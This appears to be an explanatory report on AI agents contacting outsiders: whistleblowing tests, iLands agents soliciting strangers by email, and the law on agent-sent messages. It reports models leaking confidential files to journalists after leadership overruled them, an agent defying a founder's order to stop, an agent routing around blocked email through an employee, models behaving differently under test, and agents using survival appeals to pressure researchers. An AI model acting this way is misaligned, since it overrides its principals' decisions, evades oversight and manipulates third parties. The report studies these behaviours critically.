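How readily models reported the wrongdoing consistently depended on how much autonomy their instructions gave them, whether the company's leaders were involved, and how serious the wrongdoing was. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 in the original scenario and GPT-5 about 0.25. Without the instructions granting autonomy, GPT-5's score fell below 0.05.

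Some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as pouring clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. If so, a recipient could get a confident accusation about something legal.

### Newer models in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through a scenario set inside an AI company. The agent finds evidence that the company is about to overstate the safety of a new model. Leadership reviews the evidence and rejects the concern. The employee responsible then resigns, and the evidence disappears from the shared drive.

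Models sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in three of its 20 runs, six other models did it once each, and the remaining six never did. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed a journalist private notes, internal messages and test data. An older model, Grok 4, wrote to government contacts and to people at other AI laboratories.

Blocking outgoing email didn't always stop an agent from reaching outsiders. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors but couldn't. It then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question for a channel that researchers at other companies read. She posted it herself, so a rule that only required human approval would have allowed the message. The lead researcher said the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism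 (2026).

Agents also warned private individuals. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing company tells an agent to send investors a misleading notice about their final payment. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice, found evidence of fraud, and then told investors not to rely on the notice, although the founder had ordered it to stop. *Why did my model do that* describes a model that was asked to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar. The model discovered that the main client used the product for surveillance and targeting, and sometimes, without being asked, added a warning to the email for the recipients the user had chosen.

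Anthropic's 2026 system cards suggest some improvement, though the measures they report are not specific to outreach. Anthropic reported less "self-initiated risky behavior" from Claude Sonnet 5 than from Sonnet 4.6. In its card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, it reported certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and said they were aimed at finishing the user's task. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 1,000 incidents in every 10 million completions.

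### Does it matter that a regulator invites reports?

A whistleblower office publishes its address because it wants information, and it pays people to read what arrives. It therefore has much less reason to complain about being disturbed than a researcher whose address an agent found in a résumé. Newsrooms that ask for tips also invite contact, but they may publish what they receive and usually can't compel a company to hand over documents.

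Even an office that invites reports has limited time to review them. Suppose agents do a million jobs a day on company files, and one job in 10,000 turns up real wrongdoing. If agents report 80% of the real cases and mistakenly report one harmless case in 1,000, regulators will receive 80 sound reports and about 1,000 false ones each day. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, concluded from human cases that whistleblower programmes work better with adequate staff and money. An office that planned only for human whistleblowers could have too little of either to handle reports from agents.

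A false report can also hurt people who never receive it. It can start an investigation into an innocent employee, which is far more harmful than wasting half an hour of an official's time. An agent may also disclose customers' or patients' private information to support its accusation. The recipient's consent doesn't protect any of these people.

Identification rules are also harder to apply here. Beri and Baker recommend letting whistleblowers report anonymously, but an office that receives an AI's report needs to know where it came from to check it. Naming the operator could expose an employee who set up the agent to report misconduct. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) asks whether the European Union's whistleblower protections cover people who delegate reporting to an agent, and who should be liable for a wrongful report. It considers both questions unresolved.

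The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for letting AI systems report misconduct. Agents working inside AI companies can read files and messages that reveal it, and developers could probably train them to investigate further and match their claims to the evidence. Developers have not yet tried to make models good at this. For now, OpenAI's published rules forbid its models from pursuing whistleblowing as a goal of their own. Anthropic's published rules direct Claude to prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining to continue.

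The reports about clean water and sugar make that caution reasonable. Its main weakness is that raising a concern internally achieves little when the people in charge are responsible for the wrongdoing. Someone else at the company could still take the evidence to a regulator, but only if the agent tells them.

### From test results to deployed agents

Lynch and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke failures and refined them against particular models, so their results are poor evidence about which model is safest. Twenty runs per model is also a small sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that leaked nothing in 20 runs could still leak up to about 16% of the time in the same scenario.

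Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Some tests may therefore make models look better behaved than they are. Dish, a newer component of Petri, runs tests with the instructions and software that a model uses in real deployments, according to IT Brief Australia. This could make tests harder to recognise and would also capture differences between agent systems like those in the Cornell study.

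The number of strangers who receive messages depends partly on how often the triggering situation arises, which a test rate doesn't measure. Agents encounter missing web pages far more often than concealed deaths in drug trials, so most people are more likely to receive a request for a lost file from an unsupervised agent than an accusation of fraud. Operators could measure the real rate by counting the messages their agents send to addresses that no user supplied.

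## Agents selling their services by email, September 2026

Agents on iLands, a platform that opened to the public in late July 2026, used up tokens with everything they did and stopped running when they had none left. This gave them a constant reason to contact strangers, and by September they were emailing journalists, academics and freelancers to ask for work or money.

### What it cost to keep an agent running

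People create iLands agents in a phone app. *iLands launches* (2026), an announcement from the company PawLogic, says that agents spend tokens whenever they reason, communicate or use tools. An agent that runs out goes dormant but keeps its records and possessions.

According to a post on X by PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, the platform had more than 27,000 agents. New agents started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and agents spent about 230 a day on average. At that rate, a new agent's balance would last roughly 13 to 43 days. Tang valued 1,000 tokens at about $1 of computing, so the average agent cost about 23 cents a day. A $20 job could keep it running for about 87 days if the whole payment became tokens.

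The platform as a whole was spending about $6,200 a day, so covering its costs would take around 310 jobs at $20 every day, even though one sale per agent sounds achievable. Agents can hire one another, but that only moves tokens between them. Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, doubts that the platform's human users would buy much, because anyone who wants a task done can create an agent to do it.

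Tang wrote that this scarcity reflected the cost of electricity and computing, and that PawLogic hadn't invented it. But Tang also said the company was paying much of that cost itself, and it chose how many tokens new agents received. PawLogic therefore had a lot of influence over how soon an agent needed money, even if it never told one to send an email.

### What the agents sent

Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness and welfare, started noticing the emails on September 9. He told Koebler that he had received about 40 in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research. A few only asked questions, but most asked for a donation or offered to work for pay.

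In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the journalist Ernie Smith describes an email from an agent called Leo Ashford with the subject line "Your 404 page repeats a myth I busted". Smith's error page had a poem claiming that the 404 error was named after a room at the physics laboratory CERN. The agent corrected this and offered to do research for him. Other agents made similar offers, typically for about $25. Smith is a freelancer who does this kind of work for a living.

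Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the news site Futurism received offers from AI agents of articles, fact-checking and a chance to "name any street on Earth". Koebler's list in 404 Media includes an agent that offered to watch exposed surveillance cameras for a fee and another that asked for payment to explain what an AI agent is.

| Recipient | Emails from iLands agents | Period |
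|---|---|---|
| Jeff Sebo | About 40 | One week |
| Ernie Smith | More than a dozen | Three days |
| Futurism | More than a dozen | Six weeks |
| 404 Media | Three | A few hours |

These are rough counts from people who complained about getting a lot of email, so they are weak evidence of what the average person received. They show that different agents were emailing some of the same people.

Individual emails could be quite good. Jay, the founder of DB Pro, published both emails he received after commenting on Hacker News. In one, an iLands agent called Razzlo named Jay's main competitors and offered him a research brief for $20 within 48 hours, with "no follow-up spam". The other came from an agent that handled marketing for Organ, which it described as a company run by its own agents. Jay had written that two customers had cancelled a rival product in favour of his, yet his site was advertising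 40% off. The Organ agent asked whether the discount was making up for marketing he had no time to do.

Jay thought the question was slightly unfair, since a product can be both popular and on sale, but he considered the message a decent sales email. He didn't find either message scandalous. He worried more about the effects of many operators doing the same thing, including on Hacker News, where people may share less about their work if every detail can attract a pitch.

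### An agent's record of its own campaign

An agent called Valdris emailed the games publication Rascal on September 11 to promote a five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure, priced at 2,500 tokens, or about $2.50. Codega, who writes for Rascal, found the adventure unusable, partly because it lacked the statistics needed to run its monsters. Valdris also kept a public log, which gives an unusually clear view of how an agent chooses whom to contact:

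- On September 11 it recorded the email to Rascal.
- On September 12 it read the guidelines of another games site, EN World, found that the site didn't accept AI-generated work, and sent it nothing.
- On September 15 it looked up contact details for three more publications.
- On September 16 a member of Rascal's staff replied with the publication's policy against AI, and Valdris recorded that "Rascal News said no today".

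The EN World entry is encouraging because a published policy deterred an agent from soliciting. An iLands agent called Yun told Futurism that it had also skipped an outlet with such a policy. But a policy only works if the agent looks for it first, and Valdris emailed Rascal even though Rascal had one too.

### What disclosure solved

Most of these emails were labelled as coming from an AI. Futurism's had "AI agent" in the subject line, so its staff could have deleted them unopened or set up a filter. Smith's all came from the same domain, iLands.app, so they were easy to block. Disclosure could also spare recipients from writing a thoughtful reply to a person who didn't exist, but the staff member who answered Valdris's email hadn't realised it came from an iLands agent, even though the email stated this.

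In some emails, disclosing that the sender was an AI was part of the sales pitch. Yun described running on a token budget that "drains with every action", which made finding work "a survival mechanic for me". This appeal makes sense only if the reader knows the sender is an AI. Yun's profile picture looked like a child, which Tangermann found manipulative. The emails also made running out of tokens sound worse than it was, since Tang describes the resulting dormancy as recoverable.

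Cameron Berg, an AI alignment researcher, received an email suggesting that "whether a welfare researcher will pay an agent for honest work" was an open question in his field. Tangermann reports that Berg called it the first manipulative email he had received from an AI. People who take the interests of AI systems seriously are the most likely to feel pressured by such emails, and their published work makes them easy for agents to find.

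Disclosing that the sender was an AI also didn't make clear who was responsible. An agent called Christopher emailed Kgomo, criticising how he was positioning his publishing tool and offering him a memo on the subject. The email was labelled as AI and said that "no is a complete answer". Kgomo still didn't know whether a person or the software had decided to contact him, or who would answer for the exchange if he replied. Codega could find only a username, "Maltrix", for the person who had created Valdris.

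### Why limits on each agent fail

Suppose 27,000 agents each send only one email a week to somebody on a shared list of 1,000 people. Each person on the list would receive an average of 27 emails a week.

Agents looking for the same kind of customer will probably find the same well-known people, so the emails wouldn't be spread evenly. If half of them went to the 100 most prominent people, each of those people would get 135 a week, and the other 900 would get 15 each.

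Jay suggests that an agent should stop after one message unless the person replies. That would help people whom a single agent keeps emailing, but it would allow every email in the illustration. Opting out of each agent separately would also be impractical, because someone who refused 27 new agents a week would need about 19 years to refuse them all.

Limiting how many emails each person receives from the whole platform would work much better. If iLands allowed one email a week per recipient, the people on the list would get 1,000 emails in total instead of 27,000. The platform would have to keep a shared record of whom its agents had contacted, and most agents would have to find another way to earn money.

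The usual definition of spam has a similar gap. Kgomo cites the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, which defines spam as unsolicited bulk email. A platform that sends 27,000 tailored messages a week is a bulk sender, but an agent that sends one of them is not by any normal standard. The platform would still average only about 3,900 messages a day, below the roughly 5,000 at which Gmail's bulk-sender rules apply.

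Jay's other suggestion, that agents should write only to people their owners would have contacted personally, comes closer to solving the problem because it restores a human limit on who gets contacted. Compliance would be hard to check, though, and on iLands the owner may have had no particular customer in mind.

### Tang's reply and what happened next

Tang apologised to Sebo on X and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. Tang told Berg that neither iLands nor any person had specified whom to target or how to frame the message. *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, by the iLands agent favour_ilands (2026), later quoted Tang as writing that "Agent autonomy is no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox."

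Nobody outside the company can check the review's findings. It is plausible that no person chose the recipients, which would make these messages agent-initiated in the strict sense. A user could still have asked for a sales campaign, as Codega suspects happened with Valdris. PawLogic could also still be responsible, since it had given the agents a need for money and the means to email people.

The company quickly added an unsubscribe link, which had begun to appear in its emails by September 14. Koebler confirmed that people could use it to refuse either one sender or all of iLands. Refusing all of iLands is the useful option because it avoids the 19 years of separate refusals. Tang said the company was also reviewing duplicate contacts across agents, limits on sending, and controls to stop contact.

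iLands' home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, listed 77,508 active agents on October 23, nearly three times Tang's earlier figure. If each agent sent one email a week, every person in the illustration would receive about 78 a week. The page gives statistics on agents, posts and activity on X, but not on emails or unsubscribe requests, so readers can't tell from it whether the measures Tang was considering have reduced unwanted contact.

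The home page also celebrates agents that succeeded by emailing strangers. One of them, Pip, wrote to Henry Shevlin, the philosopher whom Yue's agent had contacted in February, and got a reply and a paid commission. Another, Zack Addy, wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter, and became the platform's first verified earner of US dollars. These cases are evidence that some recipients found the emails interesting enough to answer. But they are a few successes selected from tens of thousands of agents, and Yun had reported no orders in 26 days. Publicising them also advertises the behaviour Tang had apologised for.

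The same page mentions a "First Paycheck" programme, in which an agent called Arden earned $25 for a history of a railway tunnel. It also praises Rob, a songwriting agent, for opening a public shop instead of contacting strangers. The agent favour_ilands took a similar approach on October 12, when it criticised other iLands agents for sending unsolicited emails and then invited readers of a programming site to send it claims to check. Readers can ignore a post much more easily than an email, although a site could fill up with such posts.

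### Agents without a platform

Unsubscribing from iLands doesn't stop emails from agents that run elsewhere. In late August, Kudzu, an agent running on a laptop, emailed 404 Media to disagree with one of its articles. Koebler (2026) reports in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* that Kudzu's creator had spent $147.17 on computing and the agent had earned nothing. Another email was about an agent that had found that 404 Media's robots.txt file didn't block it. The email offered a $399 audit of which AI crawlers the site did block.

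The agent that wrote to Schneier from its own mail server signed itself Tenner and asked for nothing. It claimed that other servers, including Google's and Proton Mail's, had accepted six of its seven emails, and that a smaller company's server had rejected the seventh because the agent's network address had no matching domain name. A server can accept a message without putting it in the inbox, so this is weak evidence that filters had failed. A second agent told Schneier that most providers refused mail from its server and that it was relaying its message through another service.

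Tenner complained mainly that websites blocked it just as firmly when it admitted to being an AI as they would have if it hadn't. It argued that this rewards concealment, much as voluntary disclosure does when disclosing loses sales. But website owners who want no automated accounts have little reason to favour honest ones.

Anyone who wanted to complain about Tenner would also have had trouble finding a person responsible, whereas Sebo could at least complain to Tang. The rule against using the identity of Tenner's operator protects the operator from impersonation, but it meant that the email named no human whom a recipient could ask to stop Tenner.

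Operators can also rent mailboxes made for agents. AgentMail's *The API-first email provider for AI agents* advertises inboxes that software can create automatically, and lists Gmail's sending limits among the problems the service is meant to solve. The service itself is not improper, since many ordinary assistants need a mailbox. But a sending limit on each mailbox does little to restrict an operator who can create another when the first reaches its limit.

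## How the law treats agent-initiated messages in December 2026

How the laws on unsolicited messages apply to an AI agent depends largely on whether it is selling something, whether it writes or phones, and where the recipient lives. Four examples bring out the differences:

- An agent emails a programmer to thank them for their work, as AI Village's agent did to Rob Pike.
- An agent emails a stranger to offer a research brief for $20.
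- An agent phones a restaurant in an AI voice to book a table.
- An agent emails a researcher to ask for a file that is missing from their website.

In each case the operator set the goal, but nobody approved the message.

### Email in the United States

CAN-SPAM, the federal spam law, covers only the email offering the research brief. The agent can send it without the recipient's consent if it meets the usual requirements for advertisements and the sender honours refusals.

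The thank-you note and the file request don't sell anything, so CAN-SPAM doesn't require the agent to name its operator or to stop when the recipient asks. Someone who kept getting such emails might have a harassment claim. But harassment laws often require intent to distress the victim, which would be hard to prove against an operator who didn't know about the emails.

### Can an operator initiate an email it never saw?

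CAN-SPAM applies to anyone who "initiates" a commercial email, which means originating it, transmitting it, or "procuring" another person to do so. An operator can't procure an email from its own agent, because software isn't a person. The operator is therefore responsible only if an email the agent sends counts as sent by the operator.

The law probably holds people responsible for the messages their AI agents send. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. A program can't be a legal agent the way an employee can, so it can't take the blame in its user's place.

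The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, takes a similar approach to contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can initiate an action without a person reviewing it. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) notes that under section 14, contracts made by such a program bind the person it acts for, even if that person doesn't know about them. The act doesn't settle the question for spam, because it only covers transactions between people who have agreed to deal electronically. But it makes "I never saw the message" a weak defence, and senders of bulk mail don't read every copy either.

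An operator's better defence is that it never asked the agent to send email. How well this works would depend on the operator's instructions. An operator who told an agent to email 500 bloggers plainly originated the messages. One who gave an agent a mailbox and told it to earn money probably did too, because emailing possible customers is an obvious way to do that. The defence is strongest for an operator who asked for something unrelated, such as a tidy spreadsheet, and whose agent sent an advertisement anyway. Even then, a court might hesitate to find that nobody initiated the email.

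A company that hosts agents could also be responsible. CAN-SPAM's exemption for companies that only carry mail applies if another person identified the recipients, but Kaixin Tang, whose company runs iLands, said that nobody had identified recipients for its agents. If that is right, the exemption doesn't seem to apply, and Tang's explanation may increase the company's legal risk even though it makes the company look less blameworthy.

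### Booking a table with an AI voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires consent before an AI voice calls a mobile phone or a home line. An AI agent can call a restaurant's landline without consent because the rule doesn't cover business landlines. A restaurant that publishes a mobile number for bookings has probably consented to booking calls on that number. The agent must begin any of these calls by saying who is responsible for the call, but federal law doesn't require it to say that it is an AI.

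The responsible party could be the diner or the company that makes the agent. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) describes a test that the FCC, the telephone regulator, adopted in 2015. Under this test, a call's initiator is whoever physically places it, or someone so involved in placing it "as to be deemed to have initiated it". Applying the test to phone apps, the FCC held one app's maker responsible for invitations that the app texted to users' contacts with little control by the users. It held users responsible where they chose whom to invite and when.

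By that reasoning, a diner who asks an agent for a table at a particular restaurant initiates the call, while a company whose agent chooses on its own whom to phone would initiate the calls itself.

Until November 25, 2026, people who had consented to automated calls could withdraw that consent in any reasonable way. Callers can now choose one method, such as pressing a key, replying with a set word or using a website, and ignore all others, provided that they clearly announce it in the call or text. The law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) also describes a change for calls that contain no advertising. If someone refuses one category of these calls, callers can treat the others as still permitted.

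The FCC meant the change to simplify compliance for companies, but it is a poor fit for AI agents. An agent can understand "please don't call me again," but its operator may now be free to ignore the request because the person didn't press the right key.

### How much FCC rulings count after *McLaughlin*

Federal trial courts generally treated the FCC's interpretations of the 1991 act as binding until *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* ended this practice in 2025. The case concerned unsolicited faxes, some sent to people who used online fax services. During the case, the FCC ruled that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine", as Tifft (2025) explains in *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*. The trial court thought it had to follow that ruling.

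On June 20, 2025, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the FCC's interpretation of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not bind trial courts. Those courts must now interpret the act themselves, giving the FCC's view what Lerman Senter's *Supreme Court TCPA Decision Limits FCC Interpretative Powers, Expands District Court Review* calls "appropriate deference". They soon began to disagree, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) noted that two had reached opposite conclusions about text messages on the same day.

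The FCC's 2024 ruling that AI voices are "artificial" therefore no longer binds these courts, but they will probably still follow its interpretation. The act covers "artificial or prerecorded" voices, so "artificial" presumably includes speech that nobody recorded. *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025), from the legal blog TCPAWorld, also concludes that callers still need consent.

The FCC's view that people who give out a phone number have agreed to calls is easier to challenge, because the act doesn't define consent. A court could decide that a restaurant that lists its number has agreed to calls from diners but not from machines.

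Rules that Congress specifically told the FCC to write have a stronger legal basis. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* that these rules, which include the requirement to identify the caller, should keep the force of law.

In 2024 the FCC also proposed that callers disclose their use of AI when they ask for consent, and again during each AI call, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Proposes First AI-Generated Robocall & Robotext Rules*. EPIC and other consumer groups supported these disclosures for some calls but considered them unnecessary for many others. The comment period closed that October (Federal Register, 2024). The FCC appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal since.

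The FCC has meanwhile considered loosening the consent rule. Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked for permission to use AI or recorded voices in political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The group argues that the current rules are outdated and dampen free speech, Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*. Under the proposal, callers would have to limit the number of calls and offer an opt-out. The request was still pending on October 20, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

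### State disclosure laws

Some states now go further than federal law on disclosure. Since September 2025, Maine has prohibited using a chatbot in trade with consumers in a way that could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice that it is not. Unlike California's 2018 bot law, Maine's doesn't require an intent to deceive. An operator could therefore break Maine's law if its agent signed sales emails "Anna" without being told to.

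Utah is more lenient. Under its 2025 amendments, most businesses have to disclose that a consumer is dealing with an AI only if the consumer clearly asks, which does little for someone who has no reason to suspect an AI is involved.

Newer laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. They require disclosure to people who use a companion service, so they don't protect strangers whom an agent emails.

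The laws in Maine and Utah would apply to the research brief if the recipient were a consumer. They don't cover the thank-you note or the file request, because neither involves trade. They also don't cover the restaurant booking, because the restaurant isn't a consumer.

### Canada's rule on permitting a message

Canada's anti-spam law also covers only the message offering the research brief. The agent needs the recipient's consent to send it, though a published work address may count as consent if the brief is relevant to the recipient's job. The law exempts messages that only ask a business about its services, and separate telephone rules govern most automated calls. An AI voice calling to book a table would probably have to start by saying who is calling and why.

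Canada's law handles responsibility for agents' messages better than CAN-SPAM does, because it applies to anyone who sends a message or "causes or permits" one to be sent. An operator who gives an agent a mailbox and leaves the agent unsupervised has arguably permitted whatever it sends. The law also excuses people who took reasonable care to prevent a violation, which gives operators a reason to restrict whom their agents can contact.

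Canadian operators are unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts and didn't concern spam, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent's emails.

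### What European data protection law adds

The European Union's consent rule for marketing covers the research brief. The other three messages aren't marketing, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can still apply to them because it governs the use of personal data for nearly any purpose. A named person's email address is personal data, even if they have published it.

Someone who collects personal data from anywhere other than the person concerned must inform that person under Article 14. If the data will be used to write to them, the deadline is the first message at the latest. For the missing file, a short version of the notice might read:

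> I am an AI agent run by Example Ltd (privacy@example.com). I found your address in the résumé on your website. I am using it to ask about a missing file, based on our legitimate interest in finishing a client's analysis. We will delete it after 30 days. You can object, ask for a copy or erasure of your data, or complain to your data protection authority.

A full notice would also cover what kinds of data the operator holds and who receives the data, which may include the company that runs the AI model. European regulators accept a short notice with a link to the rest. Article 14 makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort, but an operator can hardly rely on this exception when its agent is already writing to the person.

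The GDPR also gives people a right to object, and the first message must clearly mention it. If someone objects to marketing, the operator must stop. For other messages, the person has to give a reason related to their own situation, and the operator must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, which it is unlikely to have for something like a second thank-you note.

The regulation has two large gaps, however. First, it exempts individuals' "purely personal or household" activity, which can include ordinary correspondence. A hobbyist who has an agent send one thank-you note is probably exempt. But the EU's Court of Justice interprets the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court refused to apply it to a Swedish church volunteer who had posted information about her colleagues on a public web page. An individual whose agent publishes its correspondence, as AI Village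 does, could lose the exemption for the same reason.

The other gap is that the GDPR covers operators outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A Californian whose agent offers research briefs to people in Germany could be covered, but one whose agent only thanks them probably isn't.

### The AI Act's disclosure rule

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of AI systems to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with one. The provider is generally whoever developed the system, or had it developed, and released it or put it into use under their own name.

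The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted shortly before then, didn't change that date. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the omnibus gave existing systems until December 2 to comply with Article 50(2), a separate requirement to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

The AI Act itself never uses the word "agent", and the European Commission considered adding it through the omnibus but decided not to, according to Conventus Law. Instead, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the rule applies to agents:

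- An interaction counts even if the AI starts it, and a single exchange is enough.
- An AI label at the top of an email is one acceptable form of disclosure. On the phone, the agent can make a spoken statement at the start.
- A mark that only software can read is not enough. An agent therefore couldn't comply just by using the Auto-Submitted header that engineers standardised in 2004.
- If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, the agent must disclose that it is an AI whenever this is reasonably likely.
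- Messages escape the rule if a person properly reviews and sends them as the main correspondent. The mere possibility of human review doesn't count.

The Commission also expects agents to disclose whom they are acting for. This would have helped several recipients of the iLands emails, who knew that an AI had written to them but not who was responsible. However, Article 50(1) itself only requires that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could decide that the Commission went beyond the law. They were also slow to become official. The Commission approved the text in July but said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By November 5, its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI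 systems* (2026) page offered 23 language versions.

Placing the duty on providers makes sense for products with thousands of users, but it doesn't cover some operators. Someone who tells another company's agent to pose as human doesn't break Article 50(1), unless they have changed the system enough to become a provider themselves. A hobbyist who builds an agent, however, may count as a provider, and the Act's exemption for personal use covers only the duties of people who use AI systems.

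An agent that can't receive replies may also fall outside the rule, because the European Commission defines interaction as requiring the ability to exchange information both ways. Alexander Yue's agent emailed a philosopher but couldn't read his answer. It would be odd if a provider no longer had to disclose that its agent is an AI because it had made the agent unable to receive a refusal.

The AI Act exempts systems built and put into use solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human. Researchers who repeated the undisclosed Reddit experiment in the EU might therefore comply with the Act, but they would still have to follow data protection law and research ethics.

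Anyone can complain to the national authorities that enforce the rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. But Article 50(1) requires only disclosure, so a properly labelled agent can keep writing after someone asks it to stop.

### The four messages compared

The table is for cases where the European rules apply, with no exemption for the operator or the agent's provider. Where courts have not decided who is responsible, "Operator" is the most likely answer.

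| Message | Place | Consent before first contact? | What must the agent disclose? | Does a refusal bind? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you email | US | No | Nothing | No | Nobody under spam law |
| | EU | No | That it is an AI, who runs it and where it found the address | Usually, if the person gives a reason | Provider for the AI label; operator for the rest |
| | Canada | No | Nothing | No | Nobody under spam law |
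| Research brief for $20 | US | No | That it is an advertisement, and a postal address; in some states, that it is an AI | Yes, within ten business days | Operator, and perhaps the platform |
| | EU | Yes for individuals; countries decide about companies | The same as for the thank-you email | Yes | Provider for the AI label; operator for the rest |
| | Canada | Yes, but publishing a work address may imply it | Who is sending it and how to reach them | Yes, within ten business days | Anyone who sends, causes or permits it |
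| AI call to book a table | US | Only for a mobile number, and publishing it probably counts | Who is responsible for the call | Only for a mobile number | Whoever initiates the call |
| | EU | No | That it is an AI and, under the guidelines, for whom it acts | No specific right for a company | Provider |
| | Canada | No | Probably who is calling and why | No specific right | The caller |
| Request for a missing file | US | No | Nothing | No | Nobody under spam law |
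| | EU | No | The same as for the thank-you email | Usually, if the person gives a reason | Provider for the AI label; operator for the rest |
| | Canada | No | Nothing | No | Nobody under spam law |

### No known penalty for an agent's operator

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator was publicly known to have penalised an operator for unsolicited messages that its AI agent had chosen to send. The iLands emails became widely known only in September, and the AI Act's disclosure rule was four months old. In the United States, recipients can't sue under CAN-SPAM, and a few dozen $20 offers are unlikely to be a priority for the FTC.

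In the closest American case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent used customers' Amazon accounts to shop for them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) interprets the court's preliminary injunction as a sign that an agent may need permission from both the customer and the website. Such a requirement wouldn't help someone who receives an unwanted email, because sending one doesn't require access to the recipient's account.

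### Messages that sell nothing

Spam laws in the United States and Canada do not protect someone who replies "Stop" to a thank-you note from an AI agent, even if the agent keeps writing. Europeans have more protection, but it is weakest against hobbyists and foreign operators, who were behind several of the best-known cases.

Limiting the law to commercial messages also creates a loophole for agents that sell things. An agent could open with a friendly question about someone's work and make its offer only after they reply. One of the agents that emailed Jay did something similar when it asked about his discount.

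An agent's instructions may be the best evidence of its purpose. An operator who tells an agent to find customers usually leaves a written record, whereas a human salesperson may never write down why they sent a friendly email. But the American and Canadian tests for a commercial message depend mainly on the message itself and how a reasonable reader would understand it. A convincing enough opening question could therefore count as non-commercial under both tests, even if the agent was told to sell.

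## Proposed rules for approval, identification and refusal

AI developers, agent platforms and mailbox providers can restrict what agents send without waiting for a new law, and most current proposals depend on these companies. They could require a person to approve every first contact and require agents to carry proof of who runs them. A recipient's single refusal could apply to many senders. Providers could also limit how many strangers each operator contacts.

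### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to covering strangers in one rule. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can offer advice but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. The document also counts sending an email as a side effect, like spending money or deleting files, and tells models to disturb users and non-users as little as possible. OpenAI revised it in August 2026, but the changes described in the company's *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, so these rules probably still apply.

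For long tasks, the *Model Spec* has the user and the model agree on a "scope of autonomy", which sets out which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields that software can check, such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline. These fields could easily include a maximum number of first contacts. If the operator set it to five, the software could block an email to a sixth stranger whatever the model decided.

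Models don't always behave as their developers intend. In the Cornell tests, GPT-5 sometimes contacted strangers, or prepared to, when a web page was missing. OpenAI released GPT-5 before it published this version of the *Model Spec*, so newer models may do better.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally sets a higher standard for unrequested behaviour than for behaviour that a user or operator requested. Claude should also give weight to the interests of third parties. Emailing a stranger is therefore harder to justify when the agent chose the recipient than when the user did.

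*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes another clause, under which Claude must never deny being an AI to a "user" who sincerely wants to know. Someone who receives an unexpected email may not count as a user. But the constitution also says that Claude should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with, which is broad enough to include the recipient.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to customers, who are responsible for what their agents do. It bans spam, which it doesn't define, and bots that claim to be human. Agents that communicate directly with "external users" must disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of a chat session or in the product's interface. This rule suits chatbots better than email, and it doesn't require the agent to name its operator.

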